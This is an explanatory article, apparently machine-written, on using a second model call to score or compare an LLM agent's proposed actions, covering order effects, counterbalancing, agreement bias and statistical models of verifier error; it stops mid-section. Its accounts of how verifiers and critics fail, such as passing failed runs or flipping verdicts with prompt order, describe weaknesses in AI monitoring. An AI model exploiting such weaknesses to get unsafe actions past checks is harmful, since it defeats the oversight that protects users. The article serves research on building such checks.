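# Checking an LLM agent's actions by score or by comparison: order effects, counterbalancing and consistency

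## What it means to check an agent's action by score or by comparison

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) with access to tools. A program around the model turns the text it generates into database searches, file edits, shell commands or payments. Some agent mistakes cost money or destroy data, so developers may add a second model call to judge what the agent proposes to do or has done. This call can score one proposed action on a scale, or compare two and pick the better one. A known weakness of comparison is that the verdict may change when the same two actions appear in the opposite order.

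Checking an agent's action by score or by comparison is a form of LLM-as-a-judge, in which a model scores, ranks or selects candidate outputs. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys LLM-as-a-judge methods. Much of the vocabulary for these methods comes from work on written answers, but an agent's action, unlike a written answer, often changes the state of the world.

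### How an agent acts, and how a run goes wrong

*TwinCheck* (Dai and Huang, 2026) calls the agent whose proposed actions are checked the *actor*, which distinguishes it from the model that judges them. The actor works in a loop. It reads a history, which contains the task and everything that has happened so far, and proposes one action. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, executes the action. The environment (a file system, a shop's order database, a website) returns an observation, such as a printed result or an error message. The harness adds the action and the observation to the history, and the actor reads the updated history and proposes its next action.

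Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, a study of agents that work through a command-line terminal, write the history before step t as

hₜ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where o₀ contains the task instruction, each a is an action and each later o is the terminal's feedback. On two terminal benchmarks the median task took one of their agents 21 and 28 steps. The actor samples each action from a probability distribution, so two draws from the same history can give two different commands. Each draw is a *candidate action*: one possible next step, whether a tool call, a command or a reply to the user. The harness can ask for one candidate and run it, or ask for eight and run only the one that looks best.

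*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates reads, such as a search or a lookup, from actions that change the state of the environment, such as modifying a record or submitting a final result. The harness can undo a mistaken read by deleting it from the history, but deleting a mistaken database edit from the history leaves the database changed.

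One wrong action can spoil a run that was going well. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows two runs at the same task, getting a small digit-recognition network to work from the command line. In one run, the agent installed a compiler and the slim version of a software library, and finished the task. In the other, it installed a large package that the task did not need, which filled the disk, and compilation failed.

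Smaller errors can do the same. Dai and Huang describe a run in which a user asks the agent to start a car's engine so as to check the fuel. The agent presses the brake pedal and starts the engine, but then proposes to release the brake, which the user hadn't requested. The benchmark's checker requires the pedal to be down at the end, so the extra call turns a success into a failure.

It is less clear how often a single action decides a run. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed runs on τ-Bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer-service tasks. They found that each additional deviation in an action that changes the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% in the airline tasks and 96% in the retail ones. A 92% cut in the odds lowers an even chance of success to about 7%. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) aligns successful and failed runs of web agents to find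 the last state they share before their actions diverge. For most of the agents, the usual first wrong step after that point was to open the wrong item's page.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) instead describes failure as a gradual drift, in which each tool call off the usual path makes another more likely, and it rejects the idea of one pivotal mistake. The two accounts have similar practical implications, because a check in the middle of a run can stop either a ruinous command or an early step of a drift, and the paper suggests monitoring at that stage. However, its finding is evidence against the idea that a verifier needs to catch only one mistake per run.

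### Absolute, pairwise and listwise verifiers

A *verifier* is a model call that judges candidate actions or finished runs. It may use a stronger model than the actor, or the same model with a different prompt. Its input is normally the task, the history, the actions or run to be judged, and instructions on how to judge. Kang and colleagues withhold the actor's reasoning for each candidate, so their verifier must judge the command itself. A verifier outputs text that a program can parse, usually a number or a letter.

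Li and colleagues write the operation as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge model J receives n candidates and returns a result R. The forms of verifier differ in how many candidates the judge receives.

An *absolute verifier* (n = 1) scores or passes one candidate without seeing another. Many papers call it pointwise. Kang and colleagues print the full prompt for theirs, in which they instruct the model to evaluate a single next action without assuming that it is better or worse than unseen alternatives. The model must predict the state that the command would produce, then reply with a short reason, the predicted state and an integer score from 0 to 10. An invalid or destructive action gets 0, useful progress with much work still to do gets 5 or 6, and a clearly correct decisive step or a safe completion backed by evidence gets 10. Scores are also capped for some actions. For example, a repeated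 test or installation can get no more than 3 unless new evidence makes the repetition necessary. To choose among several candidates, a program calls the verifier once for each and takes the candidate with the highest score.

A *pairwise verifier* (n = 2) receives two candidates together, labeled A and B, and judges which is better. The *Mid-Harness* version prompts the model to name the unresolved requirement that most separates the two actions, cite evidence from the history, predict the effect of A and then of B, and explain why one outranks the other. The reply contains this reasoning, a score from 1 to 10 for each action, and a verdict of A, B or TIE. If the verdict contradicts the scores, the program discards the reply.

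A *listwise verifier* sees all the candidates at once and picks one. In the same study, it receives them in shuffled order, each labeled with a letter, and returns a reason of at most thirty words and the letter of its choice.

The forms require different numbers of calls. For eight candidates, a listwise verifier takes one call and an absolute verifier takes eight. Comparing every pair takes 28 calls (8 × 7 / 2), and the program then needs a rule for turning the 28 verdicts into one choice.

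Whether a verifier scores or compares depends on how many candidates share its prompt, not on the form of its output. Kwok and colleagues use a prompt in which the model sees two finished runs and scores each from 1 to 20, without naming a winner. The model assigns each score with the other run in view, and each run has a particular position in the prompt, so the scores are open to the same order effects as a choice between A and B, even though they look like absolute scores.

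### Checking an action before it runs and judging a finished run

A finished run, or *trajectory*, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. Some verifiers check single actions, and others check whole trajectories. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues train a model to detect unsafe tool calls before the harness executes them. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes a training method in which a judge compares pairs of trajectories and picks the safer one. The paper's reason is that separate scores don't capture the difference between catching a problem early and stopping after the damage.

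A verifier has much more evidence about a finished run than about an action that has not yet run. Kwok and colleagues' criteria for finished runs include whether the logs and tool outputs show signs of failure and whether the final output has the expected format. Before an action runs, there is no log of what it did, so the verifier must use the history and the text of the command to predict its effect in an environment the verifier cannot interact with. Kang and colleagues regard this as a central challenge in checking actions.

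Comparing finished runs also requires more copies of the environment than comparing candidate actions. Picking the best of three runs means carrying out all three, each in a fresh copy. This is routine on a benchmark but often impossible elsewhere. For example, a shop cannot charge a customer three times in order to compare the results. Choosing among candidate actions needs only one environment, because the harness discards the rejected candidates without executing them.

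For research, however, finished runs are easier to use. A team can store a set of them and test any number of new verifiers on it. A verifier that chooses actions changes what happens next, including which candidates appear later, so testing its effect on task success requires new runs. Published evidence therefore comes from both levels, and a result about finished runs is at best weak evidence about single actions, where the verifier has less to read. Kwok and colleagues also work between these levels, applying their verifier to the part of a run completed so far to gauge progress.

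### One pair of actions in two orders

This invented example follows the pattern of an illustration in *TwinCheck*, in which an agent reuses an outdated card from earlier in a conversation. A customer of an online shop wants to pay for an order. Early in the conversation, the actor looked up the account and found a card ending 5561. The customer has since asked to pay with the card ending 8107, which the shop also has on file. The actor produces two candidate actions. Action X charges the card ending 8107, and action Y charges the same amount to the card ending 5561.

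An absolute verifier gets two separate prompts. The first contains the conversation, a description of the payment tool, action X and an instruction to rate the action from 0 to 10. The verifier returns 7. The second prompt is identical except that Y replaces X. The verifier again returns 7, because the call is valid, the amount is right and the card belongs to the customer. The two actions are now tied, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines which card is charged.

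A pairwise verifier gets one prompt with the same conversation and both actions, X labeled A and Y labeled B. It returns A, which means it chose X. The card number is the only difference between the candidates in this prompt, which is one reason to expect comparison to help. The example isn't evidence that it does, because a careful absolute verifier would have given Y a low score for ignoring the customer's request.

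Putting X under the label A was an arbitrary choice. *Forward order* is the pair as A = X and B = Y, and *reversed order* is the same pair as A = Y and B = X. Neither is the natural one. The possible results look like this:

| Prompt | What stands in it | Reply | Action it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, first call | X alone | 7 out of 10 | neither |
| Absolute, second call | Y alone | 7 out of 10 | neither |
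| Pairwise, forward order | A = X, B = Y | A | X |
| Pairwise, reversed order, stable verdict | A = Y, B = X | B | X |
| Pairwise, reversed order, flip | A = Y, B = X | A | Y |

A verifier that judges actions by their content should change its letter when the order changes, because X has moved to the other slot. If it replies A both times, its preferred action has changed. This is a *flip*, and it is easy to misread in a log because two identical letters look like agreement. In the card example, a flip means that the layout of the prompt, rather than the customer's request, determines which card the shop charges.

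*Position bias* is a systematic tendency to prefer whichever action is in a particular slot of the prompt. A single flip does not establish it, because a model may also give different answers to the identical prompt. Separating the two causes takes many pairs and repeated calls. A biased verifier also does not flip on every pair. If it mildly favors slot A, it can still choose X in both orders when X is clearly the better action.

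In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report a real flip in the judging of chat answers. GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer to an open-ended question when that answer came first, but preferred Vicuna-13B's when the order was reversed. An obvious precaution is *counterbalancing*, which means presenting the pair in both orders so that each candidate appears equally often in each position. Dai and Huang do this with the actor's proposed action and a possible replacement, before the action runs.

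Judging each pair of answers in both orders became common with Zheng and colleagues, who counted a win only when the same answer won both times. However, *JudgeLM* (2023) notes that PandaLM, another judge model of that period, also judged each pair twice. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares remedies for bias in LLM judges, describes swapping the answers' positions as the most common remedy.

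## Choosing, replacing or permitting: which decisions a comparison can settle

A harness can use a verifier to choose which of several proposals to run, to replace the actor's proposal with an alternative, or to permit or block a single action. Knowing that one action is better than another is enough for choosing between them. It helps with deciding whether to replace an action but is not sufficient, and it cannot settle whether the harness should permit an action.

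### Three decisions about one card payment

In the card example, the actor produced both X, which charges the card the customer asked for, and Y, which charges the outdated one. If the harness must run one of the two, the decision depends only on which is better, so a pairwise verifier that correctly prefers X is sufficient.

Suppose instead that the actor proposed only Y, and a second model call produced X as a possible correction. The harness will run Y by default. If the verifier picks X, that is a reason to switch, but how strong a reason depends on how often the actor is right and how often the verifier is wrong.

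Now suppose the customer has also told the shop not to charge any card until it confirms a delivery date. That makes both X and Y wrong. A pairwise verifier may still correctly prefer X, because charging the right card too early is a smaller mistake than charging the wrong one. But if the harness treats a win as permission, it will charge the card against the customer's instructions. A verdict of TIE doesn't help either, because two actions can tie whether both are good or both are bad.

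Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trace this limit to the mathematics of comparison. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, each candidate has a quality R, and

P(X beats Y) = exp(R_X) / (exp(R_X) + exp(R_Y))

Adding the same constant to both qualities leaves this probability unchanged. A pair of excellent actions therefore has the same comparison probabilities as a pair of terrible ones if the quality gap within each pair is the same. More comparisons of this kind make the ranking more precise, but they cannot show where on the scale an action becomes acceptable.

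Some actors often propose only wrong candidates. Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, sampled candidate actions from a small model that controls a simulated household robot. At least one candidate was correct in 68% of cases with two candidates, 79% with four and 89% with ten. Even a perfect comparison of two candidates would therefore have picked a wrong action in almost a third of cases. The figures are approximate because another language model (OpenAI's o3) judged which actions were correct.

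### Why a bad replacement costs more than a missed one

If the harness rejects a good alternative, it runs the actor's proposal, as it would have without a verifier, but accepting a bad alternative can turn a success into a failure. The better the actor, the more chances the harness has to accept a bad alternative in place of a good proposal.

In a hypothetical case, an actor proposes 200 actions, 180 of them right. Each proposal comes with an alternative that is right only when the proposal is wrong. A verifier that picks the better action 85% of the time replaces 17 of the 20 wrong proposals, but it also replaces 27 of the 180 right ones. Using the verifier therefore reduces the number of right actions from 180 to 170.

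Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured the same trade-off on whole tasks. They ran agents with and without a critic, a small model that predicts during a run whether the run will fail. When the critic's estimate passed a threshold, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The effect depends on three rates:

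- p, the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic
- r, the share of those failures that become successes with the critic (recoveries)
- d, the share of the agent's successes that become failures with the critic (disruptions)

The change in the success rate is p·r − (1 − p)·d, so intervening helps only if p > d / (r + d).

The critic predicted failure well. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen failing case above a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. Yet its interventions improved none of the three agents on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% under the least harmful version of the intervention. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without intervention, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with interventions at the same rate but at random steps. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come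 from interrupting the agent at all.

The inequality also identified a case where intervening was worthwhile. A 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks, gave a failure rate of about 89%, a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The failure rate exceeds the resulting threshold of 82%. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of this kind before turning on such a system.

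Their critic never supplied a better action, so the agent had to find one itself. A replacement that a verifier has already compared with the original may disrupt fewer runs. But the inequality still applies, and a developer can estimate its terms only by comparing task outcomes with and without replacement. Dai and Huang's rule allows for the asymmetry by keeping the actor's action unless the alternative wins in both orders and its score reaches a fixed threshold.

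Choosing between finished runs avoids the disruption of intervening during a run. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would add 4 to 8 percentage points, while choosing perfectly between two finished runs would add 7 to 11. Choosing this way requires a harness that can carry out the task twice.

### Absolute verifiers pass too many failures

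Permitting an action requires judging whether it is good enough, which is what an absolute verifier is meant to do. But absolute verifiers have their own weakness, a strong tendency to approve of what an agent has done even when it has failed. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this *agreement bias*.

They used about 1,300 finished runs to test models that read text and images. The tasks came from VisualWebArena, which simulates websites such as shops and forums, and OSWorld, which simulates a desktop computer. Each model, acting as the verifier, received the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, and labeled the run a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as a pass. The researchers repaired faults in VisualWebArena's outcome checks, then compared the models' labels with the checks from both benchmarks.

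The researchers summarize their results by saying that verifiers caught as few as 50% of failed runs, but some models caught less than half. The table shows four of the fourteen model configurations, before and after the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Verifier | Successes passed | Failures caught | Successes passed, with remedy | Failures caught, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
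| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

A developer who ranked these verifiers only by the share of successful runs they approved would get almost the reverse of the right order. The stronger models caught more failures, so later models may well do better than GPT-5, but even GPT-5 approved more than a fifth of the failed runs.

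Rewording the instructions did little to reduce the verifier's bias toward calling runs successes. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates, including numerical scales, verbal labels, reordered criteria and rephrased labels. On average, the verifier called 70% of runs successes when the true share was 57%. Templates with only two labels, success and failure, made the bias slightly worse, while adding a third label for partial success reduced it. Some templates offered an "uncertain" option, but the models chose it for only 1% or 2% of runs.

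Two common repairs, majority voting and calibration, also failed. Majority voting over repeated verdicts removes random error, but on failed VisualWebArena runs a single verdict was right only 48% of the time, so the majority was often wrong too. Calibration adjusts the scores or the passing mark afterwards. When the researchers asked for numerical scores, however, 74% of runs landed in the top tenth of the scale, and no passing mark can separate good runs from bad ones with the same score.

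The remedy splits the check into two calls. In the first, the model gets the task and the opening screenshot, but not the agent's actions, and describes how people usually do such a task. In the second, it judges the run with that description in the prompt. This raised failure detection by up to 25 points and accuracy by up to 14, but most of the verifiers also rejected a few more successful runs.

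Better detection also helped agents that received the verifier's feedback while they worked. On VisualWebArena, the agent alone completed 45% of tasks. With the ordinary verifier it completed 46%, and with the two-step verifier 54%. In a simulated robot task, the ordinary verifier lowered the success rate from 24% to 16%, while the two-step version raised it to 32%.

Agreement bias probably does more harm when a verifier permits actions than when it chooses among them. If the bias raised every candidate's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but more bad actions would pass a fixed threshold. Scores also bunch near the top, which makes choosing harder because it produces ties like the two 7s in the card example. These results all come from whole or partial runs, so they are weaker evidence about single proposed actions.

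### Choosing with absolute verdicts

Absolute verdicts can still support a good choice among actions. At each step, Singhi and colleagues sample sixteen candidate actions, each with the actor's reasoning. The verifier receives one candidate at a time, writes out its reasoning and ends with a yes or no on whether the action is correct. It does this five times per candidate. The program averages the five verdicts, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and runs the candidate with the highest average. The average has six possible values, so it can rank candidates more finely than a single yes or no.

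The method takes 96 model calls per step, 16 for the actor and 80 for the verifier. The calls can run in parallel, which kept the time per step to 8 seconds, up from 3.

On LangR, a benchmark of household instructions with unfamiliar wording or structure, average success rose from 65% to 71%. On EB-ALFRED, a similar benchmark, it rose from 44% to 49%. The same 3-billion-parameter verifier also raised a 72-billion-parameter actor's success rate on EB-ALFRED from 30% to 38%.

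These gains depended on training. With the same 3-billion-parameter model as a verifier but no training for the job, success was 64% on LangR and 44% on EB-ALFRED, no better than with no verifier. The trained version learned from successful runs and from failed ones that o3 invented, with an explanation of what was right or wrong at each step. The study is evidence that absolute verdicts can work, but it didn't include a pairwise verifier, so it can't show whether they work better than comparison.

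The program also ignores part of the information in the verdicts, because it runs one of the sixteen candidates even if every one receives five noes. A harness could instead stop and ask for new proposals when no candidate's average reaches a minimum. The developer could then use the same verdicts to permit actions as well as to choose between them, although agreement bias would limit how far the minimum could be trusted.

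### Adding a fixed point to a comparison

A comparison can inform a decision to permit an action if one of the options has a known standing. The simplest addition is a "neither" option. Rho and Lee train a scoring model on choices among two texts and a third option, which is to reject both. They set the quality of rejection at zero, so that

R(y) = log P(y chosen) − log P(neither chosen)

A positive score means the labeler is more likely to choose the text than to reject everything on offer. This gives the scale a fixed zero, which Bradley–Terry comparisons lack.

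A fixed point isn't enough when there are many candidates. In a small synthetic test, a model continued movie reviews and a sentiment classifier stood in for the human labeler. Across 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable texts that the scoring model approved rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with the highest-scoring of 32. The highest of 32 imperfect scores is more likely than a single score to belong to an overrated text.

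Rho and Lee therefore raise the passing mark, τ, as the number of candidates grows. If F(τ) is the chance that one candidate for a difficult prompt scores no higher than τ, the chance that all N candidates score no higher than τ is F(τ)ᴺ. They choose τ so that F(τ)ᴺ = F(0), which keeps the chance of approving a candidate on a difficult prompt the same as with a single candidate and a passing mark of 0. The mark was 0.26 for four candidates and 0.75 for 32. With one check after 16 candidates and another after 32, wrong approvals fell to 63, and average quality dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466.

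Rho and Lee trained their model to use the rejection option. A verifier that is only prompted may not use it, just as the models in the agreement-bias study rarely chose "uncertain". Before relying on "neither", a developer would need to test it on pairs in which both actions are known to be wrong.

The second candidate can also be "do nothing." In the card example, the verifier would compare charging the card ending 8107 with making no charge and asking the customer to confirm. Beating this option is meaningful evidence for the action if waiting is acceptable, but weak evidence if waiting is itself harmful, as when a payment deadline is about to pass.

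Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) use a version of this in *DoppelVet*. They study agents that store lessons from past tasks as notes or programs, and they check each proposed update before the agent keeps it. For one set of customer-service conversations, the second candidate is a run of the same task without the new note. They have already checked this run for safety violations. On a separate tool-use benchmark, they compare each run with a known safe run of another task. For one verifier, AUROC for detecting unsafe runs was 0.646 without a reference, 0.717 with a random safe run and 0.771 with a similar one.

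The full method adds thresholds and the option to abstain:

1. A program searches for an alternative update that gets the same result from the agent's existing check but behaves differently.
2. The harness runs both updates from the same starting state.
3. A verifier scores how risky the proposed update is compared with the alternative, once in each order, and the program averages the two scores.
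4. The program admits the update if the average is below a lower threshold, rejects it if the average reaches an upper one, and abstains in between. It also abstains if the two orders disagree or if it finds no suitable alternative.

Abstaining leaves the agent's memory unchanged. An update must also pass ordinary software checks, such as a format check. The program never stores the alternative just because it won the comparison. As Duan and colleagues write, a preference for one update over another doesn't show that either is safe.

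They tested the method with nine verifier models. In simple grid games, where the updates are short programs, average AUROC for detecting harmful updates rose from 0.762 with absolute checks to 0.940 with the method. In the customer-service conversations, it rose from 0.681 to 0.826. The gain was small where the absolute verifier was already strong. Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.994 to 0.996 in the games and from 0.895 to 0.937 in the conversations.

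The researchers also let 464 starting programs in the games update themselves ten times. With the agent's existing check, 30.4% became less safe at some point than they were at the start. An absolute verifier reduced this to 10.8%, and DoppelVet reduced it to 0.4%. DoppelVet still accepted about 90% of the safe updates it had the chance to keep, so the reduction did not come from rejecting nearly everything.

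The evidence for notes written in ordinary language is weaker. Among 28 pairs of notes that earned the same task reward but differed in safety, the verifier picked the safer one 17 times, not far above chance. When agents used the selected notes in new conversations, they broke the rules in 34 of 176, compared with 40 for notes that the existing check selected. DoppelVet's verifier also has access to what each update did when the harness ran it, whereas a verifier checking a payment before it is executed has no such results.

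Abstention means something different in each decision, because the harness must still act. For each decision, the table shows what abstention means and which form of check is suitable.

| Decision | Suitable form | If the verifier is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among proposals, at least one of them acceptable | Pairwise or listwise comparison, or absolute scores that separate the candidates | Run any of the closely matched candidates |
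| Choose among proposals that may all be wrong | Comparison with a "neither" option, or an absolute check of the winner | Run none and ask the actor for new proposals |
| Replace the actor's proposal | Pairwise comparison with a threshold for switching | Keep the actor's proposal |
| Permit or block one action | Absolute check tested on known failures, or comparison with an acceptable "do nothing" | Hold the action and ask a person |

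## Why comparing two actions can be more reliable than scoring each alone

A harness that must choose between two proposed actions can compare them in one pairwise call, or score each in a separate absolute call and run the one with the higher score. Which method picks the better action more often depends on the errors in each kind of judgment. A simple statistical model shows when comparison is more accurate.

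### A model with noise and a slot effect

Suppose each action has a true value u, for example how much it raises the chance of completing the task. An absolute verifier gives the action a score

S = u + b + e

Here b is an offset that both calls share, such as a general tendency to score high. The noise e differs from call to call and has standard deviation s. If action X is better than action Y by an amount d, the gap between their scores is

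S_X − S_Y = d + e_X − e_Y

The gap contains two independent errors, so its standard deviation is s√2. If the noise is normally distributed, X gets the higher score with probability Φ(d / (s√2)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than z.

A pairwise verifier measures the difference d directly, with noise of standard deviation t. It also favors whichever action comes first by a slot effect p. The measurement is d + p plus noise when the better action is first, and d − p plus noise when it is second. The verifier therefore picks the better action with probability Φ((d + p) / t) when that action is first and Φ((d − p) / t) when it is second.

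The table uses d = 0.5, s = 1 and t = 0.8, with three values of p. All of these numbers are invented to show how the errors interact.

| Method | Better action first | Better action second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Comparison, p = 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Comparison, p = 0.6 | 92% | 45% | 68% |
| Comparison, p = 1 | 97% | 27% | 62% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a single comparison in a random order. With no slot effect, comparison is 9 points more accurate than separate scoring. A slot effect of p = 0.6 raises accuracy to 92% in one order but lowers it to 45% in the other, which removes about half of that lead. The two methods are equally accurate at about p = 0.88, and comparison is worse at p = 1.

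The precision of the comparison matters just as much. With no slot effect, comparing picks the better action more often than scoring does whenever the comparison's noise, t, is less than s√2, which is about 1.41 here. A comparison can be noisier than a single score and still choose better than two scores, because each score adds its own error. At t = 1.2, for example, comparing picks the better action 66% of the time. Comparing is more reliable only if it measures the difference more precisely than a pair of scores does and its slot effect is small.

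Both methods do better when the gap in value is larger. With d = 2, separate scoring picks the better action 92% of the time, and comparison picks it 95% of the time even with p = 1. Flips also become rarer. With p = 0.6, two independent calls in opposite orders disagree on 54% of pairs when d = 0.5, but only 4% when d = 2.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, make a similar argument from the Bradley–Terry model. They expect inconsistent verdicts on pairs of similar quality, where a mistake does little harm to the overall ranking, and they support this with a simulation and two sets of human-rated texts. But an agent's actions can have similar wording and differ in value. The two payments in the card example differ by four digits, and only one follows the customer's request.

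### Why a generous verifier can still rank well

People often argue for comparison because scores are badly calibrated. A lenient verifier gives almost everything an 8, while a comparison needs no scale. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), a study of human raters, lists this among the advantages of comparison. It is a real advantage when a lenient rater scores one item and a harsh rater scores the other.

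But it doesn't apply when the same verifier scores two actions from the same history. Both scores then include the offset b, so it changes neither the difference between them nor which is higher. If b rose from 0 to 3 in the model above, the program would still pick the better action from separate scores 64% of the time.

Like agreement bias, the offset causes errors when a program compares a score with a fixed threshold or with a score from another point in the task, where b may differ. An action that scores 8 at step 3 is not necessarily better than one that scores 6 at step 20, because the verifier may give higher scores to equally good actions early in a run.

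The part of a score that all candidates share can be large. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chat answers from 0 to 100 and analyzed 5,000 prompts with four answers each. About 74% of the variance in scores was between prompts, and the other 26% was between answers to the same prompt. The variance between prompts partly reflects real differences in quality, because some prompts received weaker answers from every model, but it doesn't help to choose among the answers to one prompt.

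A developer who looks only at correlation across a whole dataset can badly overrate a verifier that scores each answer alone. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across the whole dataset, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would achieve.

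The offset cancels only if it is the same for both actions, so leniency toward one style of action does not cancel. Cancellation also fails near the top of the scale, where an offset of 3 pushes actions with true values of 7.5 and 9 both to the maximum of 10, and the program can no longer distinguish them.

Absolute scores also have an order effect. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that models tend to prefer score options at particular positions in the rubric. If two calls score the two actions with the same rubric, this preference probably shifts both scores partly by the same amount. It could also pull two different scores toward the same option, creating a tie.

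### What could make a comparison more precise

If the shared offset cancels either way, the advantage of comparison has to come from smaller noise. A pairwise verifier that in effect scored each action independently and then subtracted would have t = s√2, the same as two separate calls. It does better only if its errors about the two actions tend to go in the same direction. If the correlation between those errors is r, then

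t = s√(2(1 − r))

The value t = 0.8 in the table corresponds to r = 0.68. This relationship is a special case of the law of comparative judgment, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927 to describe how people compare things such as handwriting samples.

One hypothesis for why the errors might go in the same direction is that the actions share a reference point. A rubric phrase such as "useful progress" is vague, and a model may interpret it strictly in one call and loosely in the next. Because the interpretation changes between calls, this error is part of e, not b, and doesn't cancel when a program compares separate scores. In a pairwise call, the model may apply one interpretation to both actions. Similarly, if the verifier wrongly predicts something about the environment, such as that a file exists, the error may affect both actions about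 equally.

The other hypothesis is that showing both actions directs the model's attention to where they differ, such as the card number in the card example. A verifier that sees only action Y has to check the tool, the amount, the account and the card, and nothing in the prompt marks the card number as the important detail.

Shah and colleagues provide some evidence from people. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Each person received, at random, a version that asked for either numbers or comparisons. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same person was larger, counting a tie as half an error.

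Direct comparisons had a lower error rate than comparisons converted from numerical estimates in all seven tasks. The rates were 6% against 18% for the areas of circles, 17% against 46% for distances between cities, and 13% against 17% for people's ages in photographs. Two of the tasks had no correct answers, so for those the researchers measured disagreement between people. Each converted comparison used two answers from the same person, which canceled any constant tendency to guess high or low, so that tendency can't explain the advantage of direct comparison. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare by first estimating each quantity and then ordering the estimates.

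It is an open question whether the same is true of language models. In *Split and Merge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested something close to the attention hypothesis. They cut two chat answers into segments and placed matching segments next to each other in the prompt. When the judge had to name the better answer, GPT-3.5's order consistency rose from 78% to 89%, and GPT-4's from 93% to 97%. But their method tries a different split if the first one produces conflicting verdicts, and a second attempt would raise consistency even if aligning the segments did nothing. Five human raters also agreed with the judge more often when it used the method, which is better evidence that aligning the segments improved its choices.

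A developer can choose between scoring and comparison without knowing why one is more reliable. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgments of each kind on items with known answers and estimating the noise in each. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) supports this approach when the goal is to estimate the values of many items. With enough measurements spread evenly over the items or pairs, the noise levels and the range of true values determine which form has the lower error, regardless of the number of items or measurements. Neither analysis includes a slot effect, so for a language model the developer would have to measure that as well.

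### How coarse scores create ties

Separate scores can also tie, which the noise model leaves out because it treats scores as continuous. If two actions deserve 7.3 and 6.8 but the verifier must return a whole number, both get a 7 even if its estimates are perfect, and the program has to choose at random.

Asking for a score out of 100 may not prevent ties. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. In sets of four answers, at least two shared the top score 99% of the time.

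Landesberg then gave the same model 7,000 pairs of answers to compare directly, with a tie as one of the permitted verdicts.

| Result on the same 7,000 pairs | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when the judge picked a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement when a tie counts as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs that the separate scores had left tied. On 3,662 such pairs where the reference had a preference, comparison named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. The model could evidently tell many of these answers apart even though it had scored them equally. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the overall accuracy. Landesberg also cautions that comparison did not always help when the judge had to choose among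 four answers with a limited number of calls.

However, when two answers' scores tie, a comparison that picks a winner isn't evidence that the answers differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models each compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair, in random order. The same models scored each answer 50 times. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the comparisons often had a clear majority winner. On average, 13.6% of the individual verdicts went against the model's majority.

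Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can produce a winner even when the preference is weak or nonexistent. That may be right, but the study has no independent labels showing which answer was better. The answers also averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the scale's upper limit may have hidden real differences. Landesberg's reference scores show that comparison can recover information lost when each answer is scored alone. Testing whether comparison also produces false differences requires pairs known to be equally good.

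### When comparison magnifies the wrong difference

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* and argue that comparison draws a model's attention to whatever distinguishes two answers, including features unrelated to quality. This is the same mechanism as in the attention hypothesis, but here it makes comparison less reliable. If the most visible difference is a confident tone, comparison gives the tone more weight than separate scoring would.

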